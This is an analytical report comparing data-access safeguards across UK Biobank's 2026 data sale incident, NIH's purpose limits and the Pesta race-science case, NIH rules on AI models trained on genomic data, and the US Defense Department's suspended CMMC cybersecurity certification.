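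The bans came much faster than any penalty in NHS England's published audits. UK Biobank wrote to three institutions within three days of the tip. It was slower to inform its full board and participants. The board heard on 21 April, a day after the government. On 23 April, a minister told the House of Commons, and UK Biobank closed the platform to all users. UK Biobank began emailing participants on 28 April and sent the last letters on 7 May, so many participants learned of the sale from the news. By 22 May, 158 participants had withdrawn from the study, slightly fewer than the 166 who left after earlier press coverage of researchers in China using its data.

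UK Biobank judged that it had contained the incident rapidly, partly because it believed nobody had bought the data. Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that UK Biobank had been advised that there were no sales. This is less reassuring given the committee's account, in which the monitoring company got an extract from one seller and the Beijing hospital apparently got a dataset from another. Sellers were willing to supply data to people they did not know, whether or not they were paid. Alibaba removed the listings and began to screen for new ones, but neither step affects copies that sellers had already passed on.

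Campaigners disputed the wider claim that the safeguards had worked. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) quotes the line that "the protection worked" and responds that the platform had a function for downloading all the data, and the data leaked. This criticism is a little unfair, because the August 2024 controls did block direct downloads of UK Biobank's own files. But the committee believes the sellers altered the data before exporting it, which those controls did not prevent.

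### Copies that the platform cannot reach

Closing the platform did nothing about data that researchers had already downloaded. The committee's estimates show how much of it there was.

| Who may hold downloaded data | Approximate number | Position under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 | May keep the data until their project ends |
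| Institutions that have not confirmed deletion | 700 | Contract has expired, but the duty to delete remains |
| Institutions with an exemption from the download ban | 200 | May keep the data, typically until the end of 2026 |
| Projects with downloads that were still running in April 2026 | 1,200 | Must delete by the project's end, April 2027 at the latest |

The committee does not say how much these groups overlap. If all 700 are among the 1,500, nearly half of the institutions that could download the data have not confirmed that they deleted it. Some have probably deleted it and ignored the reminders, while others may still be using it. UK Biobank cannot tell which. It also says that an unknown number of institutions may have taken data off the platform against its rules. The exemptions went to teams such as imaging researchers, who complained that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

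The NHS England audit contained little evidence of this. Its sample included projects that had ended, and the auditors mentioned no missing deletion confirmations among them. They did find that the confirmations proved very little about whether data had been deleted. In June 2026, the Oversight Committee was still calling for a "robust and auditable" way to deal with unconfirmed deletion, so the weakness the auditors had identified apparently remained.

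Researchers have also exposed data through careless publication. Journals commonly require researchers to post their analysis code, which many do on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Sometimes they upload a folder that contains participant-level data along with the code. By April 2026, there had been 110 takedown notices covering 197 GitHub repositories. A takedown removes the page, but people may already have copied the files. The committee also mentions less widely used sites, including Zenodo and the Chinese service Gitee.

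All of this can happen without bad intent, and a better contract would do little to prevent it. The committee's remedy is to keep the records on the platform, so that a researcher who posts a whole project folder posts only code. This seems right for new projects, but older downloads can still be posted until the institutions that hold them delete them.

### Whether anyone could identify the participants

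UK Biobank's main reassurance was that nobody was named in the data. It withholds names, addresses, exact birth dates, NHS numbers, free text and the identity of the admitting hospital. It reduces home locations to a square kilometre or a small statistical area, and to ten kilometres in thinly populated places. It blurs faces in brain scans. Each person's genetic sequence is unique, but UK Biobank argues that a researcher could identify someone from it only by finding a matching sequence with a name attached.

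UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's active cooperation. The qualification refers to a volunteer whom *The Guardian* re-identified with their consent. UK Biobank expresses its record as a rate of less than one in 500,000. That rate counts only known cases, so it is weak evidence of how hard re-identification is. Someone who secretly looked up a neighbour or a job applicant would be unlikely to report it.

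The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but it would not have made the record any easier to find. The risk to other participants depends on which facts the search required. The test is weak evidence of that risk if the search needed something only the volunteer could supply. But if a birth month and the rough date of an operation were enough, then relatives, colleagues and anyone who read a participant's social media posts might be able to find that person's record without asking.

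The committee's report is inconsistent about whether participants can be identified. In the covering letter, its chair writes that researchers receive no indirectly identifiable information. Later, the committee accepts that a motivated person could identify someone by combining the data with public sources, though not easily. It also says that research on this risk lacks hard evidence, and proposes to commission studies jointly with other research databases. It wants them to examine whether the latest AI models could make it quicker to match scattered public information to a record, and whether models trained on participants' data could reproduce that data.

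De-identification lowered the harm. A buyer on Xianyu would have received rows of codes and measurements, and would have needed to do further work to learn anything about a known individual. But the risk also depends on who holds the data and what else they know, and UK Biobank cannot control either once copies circulate.

### Repairs, and what they cost

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations on 1 June. Under two of them, incidents must reach a board committee within 24 hours, and UK Biobank must be able to write to every participant on the same day. Others call for an external security review, a review of how UK Biobank approves and penalises researchers, and a dedicated security team to look for leaked data. UK Biobank will also reconsider how much risk it will accept and commission the research on re-identification.

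The remaining two recommendations most directly address what went wrong. One is to stop participant-level data from leaving the platform. The other is to remove the copies that researchers have already downloaded and to audit a selection of those deletions, chosen by risk. UK Biobank's contract already gave it the right to carry out such audits, but the recommendation suggests that it had made little use of that right.

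UK Biobank's plans for the platform became stricter after April. Collins at first told participants that UK Biobank would limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily, and researchers heard that the platform would probably reopen in early May. A size limit would have stopped someone from taking half a million full records at once, but a small file can still hold the diagnoses of several hundred people. The committee insisted that the platform stay closed until UK Biobank had proper output checking, and said that such an incident should no longer be possible after that. This slightly overstates the protection, because checking files can't stop someone with a borrowed login from photographing the screen.

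Much of the earlier delay was due to cost. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, because so many researchers use the platform. It therefore chose to wait for an automated system, in which software that partly uses AI decides which files are safe to release. Wellcome, a medical research foundation, helped pay for the system, and an outside consultancy began work on the specification in March 2025. Under the committee's detailed timetable, the decision software is due between April and June 2027, although Collins had told participants in April 2026 to expect an automated system around the end of that year.

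Eighty salaries are a heavy burden for a charity. The closure also disrupted research. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers that they had lost access, and it terminated running analyses. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. UK Biobank also stopped taking new applications and, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), paused additions to the data until the first half of 2027. A smaller team that checked only some exports, or a quota on how many files each project could take out, might have been a reasonable stopgap in 2024. The committee does not discuss whether UK Biobank considered either.

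Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that UK Biobank would restore access only to researchers and institutions that were up to date with training, annual reports and deleting data from finished projects. He warned that anyone who posted participants' data in a public repository would face sanctions for a material breach. UK Biobank also extended every project by six months.

This condition is a stronger incentive than a reminder letter. A university with ten active teams now has good reason to chase a professor who finished a project in 2022 and never replied. UK Biobank has less influence over an institution that no longer needs the data. A confirmation also rests on the recipient's word unless UK Biobank carries out the audits that the committee recommended. UK Biobank has enforced the condition in some cases. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major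 data breach* reports that some researchers remained barred because they had not removed participants' data from private code repositories.

On 2 July 2026, during the closure, the government published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data. The guidance covers how they should decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when applications come from abroad. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics approval in the NHS, called the guidance timely after the concerns about UK Biobank. The authority described an approach built on secure research environments, controls on international access and the Five Safes.

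UK Biobank planned to reopen in stages from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not download anything. A manual checking service with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and then the automated one. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside experts confirming that the platform was secure and on approval from the public bodies that supply health records. UK Biobank was also adding controls on what researchers could upload. According to SC Media, the new platform has compulsory two-factor login and logs users out after 15 minutes of inactivity. These measures make it harder to use a colleague's account without their knowledge, though a willing colleague can still pass on a login code.

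The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from 13 November, Collins announced on 22 October that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed the platform met security requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for the government and the national health data controllers. This time an outside firm had to test the platform before anyone could return to it, whereas before 2026 an outside body had audited UK Biobank's paperwork while researchers were already using the platform.

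By December, the return of access seemed close or already under way. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about "the dataset reopening", where a speaker from UK Biobank would explain the stages of the reopening and what users could take off the platform. It is unclear from the notice whether anyone at Manchester had regained access.

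The Information Commissioner's Office had apparently announced no decision about UK Biobank by then. The charity had reported the incident to the regulator on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. The regulator's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had broken section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The suspected sellers appear to be in China, so even a clear case could be hard to prosecute.

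## The US National Institutes of Health: purpose limits on genetic and child-development data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, supplies genetic and health data to outside researchers through repositories such as the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NIH says it has approved more than 92,000 access requests since 2007 (McIntire, 2026). Each approval covers one described project. McIntire's *New York Times* investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, concerns a professor who obtained children's data for one set of questions and used it to write about race and intelligence. The case is therefore a good test of what a purpose limit can do.

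### How NIH approves a project

NIH releases what it calls "controlled-access data" only after reviewing a request. The limits on how a dataset can be used start with what participants agreed to. If volunteers consented only to research on heart disease, NIH will not release their data for a project on depression. Other datasets cannot be used for commercial research.

The lead researcher describes the project in a data access request. McIntire reports that applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists with authorisation from their institution. The institution's signing official, who can commit it to a contract, approves the request before it goes to NIH. A data access committee at NIH then checks that the project fits what participants consented to and any other restrictions.

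The contract, called a data use certification, binds both the researcher and the institution. Judge Helene White (2025) lists its main duties in the federal appeals court ruling *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al*. As in the English contracts, the recipient must keep to the approved project, protect the data and not pass it on. It must also report each year on how it has used the data and what it has published. A researcher who needs more time applies for renewal, and one who has finished "closes out" the project with a final report and destroys the data.

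The committee sees only the applicant's description, so it can check whether a study of schizophrenia fits the consent but not whether the applicant really intends to study schizophrenia. The researcher also writes the annual reports that might reveal a change of direction.

### What Bryan Pesta asked for and what he did

Bryan Pesta was a tenured professor at Cleveland State University. In 2018 he made three requests for data from a study that had recorded the DNA, cognitive test results and mental health of about 10,000 young people in the Philadelphia area.

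| Request | Stated question | Closed out |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Do the sexes differ in general cognitive ability? | June 2019 |
| July 2018 | Does genetic ancestry predict mental health? | August 2020 |
| September 2018 | How well do polygenic scores for education and schizophrenia work across ethnic groups? | February 2021 |

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait.

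Pesta wrote the requests with John Fuerst, a graduate student. McIntire reports that in March 2018 Fuerst emailed Pesta that asking about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying racial differences in intelligence. The group believed NIH would refuse a request that stated this purpose openly. The email became public in a lawsuit that Pesta later brought. Pesta denies that he misled NIH.

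In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*, in which they claimed that genes might partly explain a difference in average cognitive ability between African Americans and European Americans. Geneticists criticised them for discounting other explanations. The authors had no data on family income, for example, and used only parents' education to account for social and economic differences.

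Pesta had also uploaded some of the genetic data to HIrisPlex-S, an online tool that predicts skin, hair and eye colour from DNA and runs on a server in the Netherlands. NIH had not approved this, and Pesta later called it an oversight. He and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, although Pesta had told the university he would use the laptop it had issued to him.

Cleveland State knew more about Pesta's plans than NIH did. Eight days before the third request to NIH, he asked the university for a paid sabbatical to study why some groups of people are smarter than others, using estimates of their ancestry. The university agreed. White points out that this clearly described the research behind the 2019 paper, which none of the three requests to NIH did. The university was well placed to notice the difference because it was a party to the NIH contract, but nobody there seems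 to have compared the sabbatical request with the NIH request.

### How NIH found out, and what it could prove

NIH learned of the problem because the group published its results. In September 2019, researchers at other universities complained, and within weeks of publication NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work on the Philadelphia data. Cleveland State left the investigation to NIH, and it took 20 months. During that time, NIH renewed Pesta's third project and approved two other requests from him.

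In May 2021 NIH found three violations, including one of the purpose limit. That finding covered only a paper about intelligence among Hispanic Americans, which Pesta had reported when he closed out his second project. The project was supposed to be about mental health. NIH did not rule on whether *Global Ancestry*, a similar paper, also broke the purpose limit.

Pesta argued in his defence that his interests had changed and that his third request covered the new topic. The third request did name intelligence as one of the traits, and it proposed to correlate genetic scores with cognitive ability separately in white and African American samples. NIH replied that work under the second project had to match the second request, whatever Pesta had proposed elsewhere.

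NIH's reading follows from the contract, which limits use of the data to the project described in the request. But NIH would have found it much harder to show a breach if Pesta had reported the same paper under his third project. An applicant who describes a project loosely enough can do work the committee never anticipated and still stay within the limit. NIH could insist on narrower descriptions, but honest researchers would then have to file an amendment each time they changed direction because of a result.

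The other two violations were easier to prove. Pesta did not dispute the upload to the Dutch server. He had also failed to report *Global Ancestry* when he renewed his second project on 29 August 2019, a day after the journal accepted the paper and a day before it appeared. He said he thought a renewal report had to list only published papers.

NIH barred Pesta from its data for three years, which Cleveland State's provost described as the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. NIH also told the university to make sure the data was destroyed and to explain how it trained its staff. When Pesta appealed, NIH upheld the findings and added violations concerning Fuerst, who apparently had some of the data and refused to destroy it.

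The university imposed a harsher penalty, dismissing Pesta in February 2022. Its investigators had found that he misused the data, published without NIH's permission, and failed to get ethics approval or approval for outside funding. Pesta sued, claiming that the university had punished him for the content of his research. In November 2025 the appeals court upheld a ruling against him, finding no evidence from which a jury could reasonably conclude that the paper's content had motivated the dismissal.

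Pesta (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that he had lost his job over "obscure research rules" and that university officials were equally at fault for the breaches. The second argument has some merit, given what the university knew about his sabbatical. It is less convincing for the upload, because the ban on sending data to outsiders is one of the contract's plainest terms.

### The second set of children's data

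The "over 20,000" children in the *Times* headline come from two studies. About 9,500 were in the Philadelphia study, and the other 11,000 or more were in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed children across the United States for a decade with brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples.

NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after it began investigating him. It did not answer when McIntire asked why. An open investigation into his use of one dataset apparently did not block his application for another, though both held genetic data on children and the suspected misuse was serious enough that NIH had stopped his work.

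The 2021 ban came before Pesta had published anything based on ABCD data, but too late to stop his collaborators. McIntire counts at least 16 papers in which the group used the data to claim that races differ biologically in intelligence. In 2024, Fuerst and his colleagues published a book that mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times. Fuerst's co-authors have included people who could not have obtained the data themselves, such as a freelance researcher in China.

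Nobody has shown that all the copies were destroyed. Pesta told the university that he had deleted his data, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy from the computer in his home. The university's investigators did not know where all the NIH data had been stored or whether any of it remained. NIH had little leverage over Fuerst because he was not a professor with access of his own to lose, and he had no tenured post from which Cleveland State could threaten to dismiss him.

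The published claims are even harder to withdraw. McIntire reports that they have circulated on white nationalist message boards, and that ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of the papers when asked about race and intelligence.

In a secure research environment, Pesta could not have kept the files at home or sent them to the Netherlands, and NIH could have closed his account in September 2019. But the group could still have run its analysis there. The results were averages and correlations, which output checking would normally let through. As at Leeds, only comparing the results with the approved project could have shown that they did not belong to it.

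Checking the whole team might have helped more. British authorities refused another of Pesta's co-authors, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, and his European colleagues access to a national genetic database because they were "not bona fide researchers". In the United States, the group worked through a professor who met NIH's criteria. Pesta said NIH had told Fuerst that he did not need to apply because he was Pesta's research assistant.

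The scientists who run the ABCD Study chose not to tell the families because they thought reading such papers would distress participants, many of whom are Black or Hispanic. Families told McIntire that they would never have joined if they had known. After the *Times* report, the study wrote to them, and its *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that some were dismayed not to have heard earlier. In *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, the ABCD Study says that no names, addresses or birthdays were released. But the families objected to how researchers had used the data, and removing names does not prevent such use.

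NIH discourages "stigmatizing research", meaning work that could promote negative stereotypes. McIntire reports that in early 2025 NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of such research in the access guidelines for one large genetic database. An applicant to that database might now be able to propose openly what Pesta's group wanted to conceal. If so, the purpose limit would not prevent the research.

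### How little NIH checks

In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined NIH's oversight. The report describes violations between July 2018 and May 2024, including research outside the approved request, access by unapproved users and compromised servers. Some researchers ignored a limit on use, for example by doing for-profit research. In other cases, somebody failed to remove identifiers from the data.

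GAO reports that NIH learned of these violations from progress reports, from researchers who admitted them, or from whistleblowers. NIH had no procedures for comprehensively monitoring whether recipients followed the rules, and it did not proactively audit their security. According to McIntire, GAO also found that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads and could be missing violations that researchers don't report.

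This makes NIH's record hard to judge. Using government records, the *Times* counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which data went to the wrong researchers, was used for an unapproved purpose or was vulnerable to theft. That is about one incident for every 1,500 of NIH's 92,000 approvals, far below the breach rate in NHS Digital's audits. Those audits also counted paperwork faults, but NIH's figure is probably low partly because NIH rarely checks for incidents.

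The Inspector General of the US health department found a related weakness in NIH's precision medicine programme, whose platform lets researchers work with health and genetic records. Digital Health Insights reports that the programme warned researchers not to download detailed records and monitored exports afterwards, but did not block the downloads. NIH replied that researchers sometimes need to download results for publication and that it tracked the volume and type of data leaving. UK Biobank had a similar arrangement until April 2026, and researchers took out participant-level data without setting off any alarm.

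### Tighter security since 2025

NIH's recent reforms have dealt mostly with theft and foreign access. Since 25 January 2025, researchers who use its controlled-access genomic data have had to attest that their institution's systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. The University of Michigan's *ATTENTION* notice says the rule covers 20 repositories and applies whether or not NIH funds the project. The rule also applies to outside IT systems and cloud providers, according to the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH.

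This is self-attestation, which gives a university a reason to spend money on security and lets NIH use the statement against it after a breach. It would probably have done little to stop Pesta, who had promised to use a university laptop and then used his own computer, because the university could still have attested truthfully to the security of every system it ran.

The same update set terms for developers, who build tools or platforms that handle the data. COGR (2024), an association of research universities, explains that developers must take security training and tell NIH about a violation or unauthorised release within 24 hours of learning of it. They must also send a fuller report within three business days.

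NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in "countries of concern" from the agency's controlled-access repositories starting 4 April 2025. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The list follows a Justice Department rule on bulk transfers of sensitive data. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that projects already under way in those countries would also end (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

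Unlike the purpose limit, this rule doesn't require NIH to judge anyone's intentions, but NIH does need to know where an applicant works. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent such incidents. The ban also excludes every honest scientist at a Chinese hospital or university. Fierce Biotech notes that Chinese scientists had heavily used one of the affected databases, which covers cancer statistics.

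In September 2025, NIH (2025) ordered its repositories to adopt common standards because their rules had developed separately. Standard procedures for granting access took effect on 1 November 2025. Security and transparency standards and common procedures for submitting data took effect on 25 February 2026. The security requirements apply to both users and repositories.

NIH may make more changes. *NIH Seeks Input on Draft Policies to Protect Human Participant Research Data* (Seger, 2026) describes two drafts that NIH released for comment in December 2025. One would specify which types of human data need controlled access, and the other would remove duplicated requirements from NIH's genomic data sharing policy.

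The reform most closely related to the Pesta case is a new portal for ABCD data, where users must complete training on responsible use and pass a test before they get access. This should help researchers who have misunderstood the reporting rules, but someone hiding their real project can pass the test as easily as anyone else.

### Models trained on restricted data

A researcher who deletes every file from NIH can still keep a model trained on the data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice NIH issued in March 2025, applied its contract to generative AI models that researchers train on controlled-access genomic data. It classed the models and their parameters, the learned numbers also called model weights, as "data derivatives", so the ban on passing on data covers them too.

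NIH treats these models differently from other results derived from data, such as averages in published tables, because the models may memorise records and later reveal them. An average over 10,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a model with millions of parameters may have room to store parts of individual genomes. Someone who has the weights can search for those parts by querying the model as often as they like.

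Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after closing out the project. The notice also forbids entering controlled-access data into public AI tools, because doing so gives the data to a third party. Pesta's upload to the Dutch server broke the same rule against giving data to third parties.

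It is uncertain how much of their training data these models reproduce. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH calls the restrictions a temporary pause and asks for evidence on how large the risk is, but gives no estimate of its own. NIH lists a 2023 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from commercial language models at scale. Those models learn from text, so the paper supports the general worry but doesn't show how often a genomic model would reveal someone's DNA. The rate probably varies a great deal, because a model that generates whole genomes has more opportunity to repeat one it has seen than a small model that predicts blood pressure from a few hundred variants.

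The notice does not say how NIH would check compliance. At close-out, NIH could ask for a list of every model trained on the data and a statement that the recipient has deleted them all. That statement would have the same weakness as other deletion certificates.

NIH could also test a suspicious model released by a former recipient. In its request, NIH mentions membership inference attacks, which use a model's response to a particular record to judge whether that record was in the training data. If the test indicated that the training data included many records from a restricted dataset, that would be evidence of a breach. But NIH would first have to find the model and get access to it, and a negative result would not prove that the model was trained without restricted data.

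The firmest control would be to have researchers train models inside a secure research environment and keep the weights there. Ordinary output checking is a poor substitute, because a person can see that a table has one row per patient but can't tell from a file of weights whose data it contains. The drawback of keeping the weights inside is that other groups could not test or build on a published model unless they also obtained access, though the current rules already impose much of that restriction. The rules also give a team with a useful model a reason to keep renewing its project, because the notice lets researchers keep using a model for as long as the project stays open.

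## US defence research and the bulk data rule: security checks backed by legal penalties

NIST SP 800-171, the security standard that NIH asks researchers to attest to, also applies to sensitive research for the US Defense Department. For years the department accepted contractors' own statements that they met the standard. It then designed a certification scheme that would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment to win a contract. It suspended these assessments in July 2026, four months before most of them were due to become compulsory. Defence contractors, including universities, now mostly assess themselves again, and may have to pay damages if they knowingly give false answers.

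### The standard and the score

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Universities also do research for it. Much of the information they handle is "controlled unclassified information", which isn't classified but must be protected under the law or government policy. An engineering drawing of a missile part could fall into this category. A less sensitive category, "federal contract information", covers other non-public material related to a contract, such as a delivery schedule.

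Since 2016 contractors have had to apply 15 basic security requirements to federal contract information. For controlled unclassified information, the department requires the 110 in NIST SP 800-171. These include rules on who can log in, what activity the system records, how staff are trained and what happens after a security incident. Contractors must also write a system security plan, which describes their computers, the connections to other systems and how they meet the requirements.

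An organisation that meets all 110 requirements gives itself a score of 110. For each requirement it doesn't meet, it deducts one, three or five points, depending on the requirement's importance. A laboratory that failed three five-point requirements and four one-point requirements would score 91, and a badly protected one could score below zero. The organisation enters its score in a department database.

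The score depends heavily on which computers the organisation counts. If a laboratory leaves a shared server out of its security plan, it can give itself a perfect score even if students store controlled drawings on it. This is a particular problem for universities, which often do defence research in fairly open buildings that they also use for teaching and other projects, as Cummings (2026) explains in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. EDUCAUSE is an association for technology staff in higher education.

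The department came to distrust these self-assessments after its Inspector General reported in 2019 that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. Congress then required it to develop a common framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and issued the final programme rule in October 2024.

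### What the certification scheme required

CMMC adds few security requirements of its own. It mainly checks whether contractors meet existing ones, and the checks are stricter for more sensitive information.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Check in the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Every three years: an outside assessment if the information is defence related, otherwise a self-assessment |
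| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | Assessment by government staff every three years |

At every level, the organisation must also affirm each year that it still complies. The officials who run a project choose the level, and the contracting officer states it when inviting bids. A bidder must have the required status by the time the department awards the contract. At Level 2 with an outside assessor, and at Level 3, this requirement amounts to a security audit before access.

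Most contracts would not have needed an outside assessor. Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* gives the department's estimate that 64% of CMMC requirements would be at Level 1 and 36% at Level 2. Most of the Level 2 requirements would need an outside assessor.

The outside assessors are private firms. The Cyber AB, a non-government organisation under contract to the department, authorises them after government staff check that each firm itself meets the 110 requirements. The organisation being assessed pays the firm. This gives the firm some reason to be lenient, because it hopes to be hired again in three years, but a firm that certifies carelessly also risks losing its authorisation.

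MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* sets out the four phases in which the department planned to introduce the scheme. Only the first has taken effect, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 beginning on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later, Level 3 assessments in 2027, and full use of the scheme in all applicable contracts in 2028.

### The suspension of July 2026

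On 13 July 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the second phase would not start in November. The department said that CMMC had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. It appointed a task force to review the whole scheme within 60 days. In the meantime, it would rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". It did not say how many government-led assessments it would do.

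*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a second memorandum from the same day, which told contracting officers how to handle existing contracts and open invitations to bid. At first it was unclear whether the department could still ask for an outside assessment in individual cases. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* notes that the first phase had allowed this but the announcement did not mention it. A further memorandum on 3 September told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

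The second phase was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. The Department of War describes the programme as "paused in Phase 1". Contractors must still assess themselves and affirm their compliance, and those that hold controlled unclassified information must still meet all 110 requirements.

The review took longer than planned. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in early September that staff were working through more than 1,100 responses from contractors and others. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the respondents supported the pause. People who object to a scheme are more likely to answer a request for complaints about it, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think.

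Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of the same reporting, says the changes include clearer guidance for assessors and credit for work done under other security standards. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. These were options, and the department had not approved a new date.

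Many contractors have kept working towards certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its survey may have reached mainly the most committed companies. But a contractor that has already paid for most of the preparation has good reason to finish if it expects the requirement to return.

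### Too few assessors

The department might have struggled to start the second phase on time even without the complaints about cost. GAO reports that the Cyber AB had authorised only 92 assessment firms by December 2025. Another 14 had passed their government check and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the check.

As a rough estimate, if 36% of the 200,000 companies needed Level 2, that would be 72,000. If only half of those needed an outside assessment every three years, the firms would have to carry out 12,000 a year, or about 130 each. The true number could be much lower, because the 36% refers to requirements in contracts and one company may hold several contracts. Demand would also have built up gradually over the phase-in. But each assessment covers 110 requirements, and the country had only 633 certified assessors.

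GAO criticised the department in March 2026 for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose of verifying that companies complied. The department agreed to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the requirement for everyone.

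Therefore, a data holder that wants to audit every recipient before access needs enough auditors from the start. NHS England avoids this problem by auditing only a few recipients each year, after they have the data. The defence scheme would have given far more complete coverage, but a shortage of assessors could have kept a qualified laboratory waiting for a contract.

### What it costs a small laboratory

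Estimates of the cost vary widely because they count different things.

| Estimate | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | Defense Department, 2021 | An assessment, depending on its type |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to a five-person company | Preparation for Level 2, the outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass |
| Up to about $600,000 | Small Business Administration, 2026 | Compliance costs for small businesses |

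Lyndon Lattie, the head of SmartCert, told the House subcommittee about the quote in November. It comes to nearly $40,000 for each person in the company. The highest figure comes from Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, who did not break it down in the statement GovConWire cites in support of the suspension.

The two larger figures seem to include work that contractors already had to do. Companies that hold controlled information have had to meet the 110 requirements for years, whether or not anyone checks. If a company already meets them, certification adds mainly the assessor's fee and the time spent gathering evidence. If it doesn't, most of the bill may be for overdue security work. The suspension saves a compliant company an assessment and can save a non-compliant one much more, but only if that company continues to break its contract.

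Responses to the review seem to bear this out. Hive Systems describes a Federal News Network investigation of the department's internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often mentioned the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and some also complained about assessors' fees. The department's case for the pause would be stronger if it had published how much of the cost came from the outside assessment alone.

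Universities have a reasonable complaint about paperwork. Cummings reports EDUCAUSE's view that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Some requirements also assume that an organisation runs its own computers, but many small organisations use cloud services and cannot change or document every setting. A laboratory with one part-time administrator may spend weeks writing policies for equipment that belongs to its cloud provider. EDUCAUSE has an interest in lighter rules for its members, but the department could fix the mismatch with cloud services without lowering its standards.

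The department could also reduce costs by marking its information more carefully. Witnesses at the November hearing said contractors often have to protect an entire package of documents because nobody has identified the sensitive part. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, said suppliers who do work such as heat treatment need engineering drawings, and that it is hard to remove the sensitive details without also removing the instructions. Officials also sometimes put security clauses in contracts for university research that will never involve controlled information.

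Few of the officials responsible had been trained in the scheme before it began. GAO reported that 267 people had completed the department's introductory online course by September 2025. The programme's managers hoped that about 113,000 would complete it within a year of the start. Recipients can't make up for the officials' lack of training, because they must protect whatever their contracts require.

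Two of the witnesses proposed that small suppliers work in shared secure online environments instead of building their own. These would resemble the secure research environments used in health research, and one operator could meet many of the requirements for hundreds of companies. The department has tried this with a pilot cloud service, which had 75 participants in July 2025. The idea has limits in manufacturing because machine shops still need printed drawings on the floor, as Giddens told the subcommittee.

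### What a certificate proves, and for how long

A certificate from an outside assessor is better evidence than a self-assessment. The assessor could notice, for example, that a shared server was missing from a laboratory's security plan.

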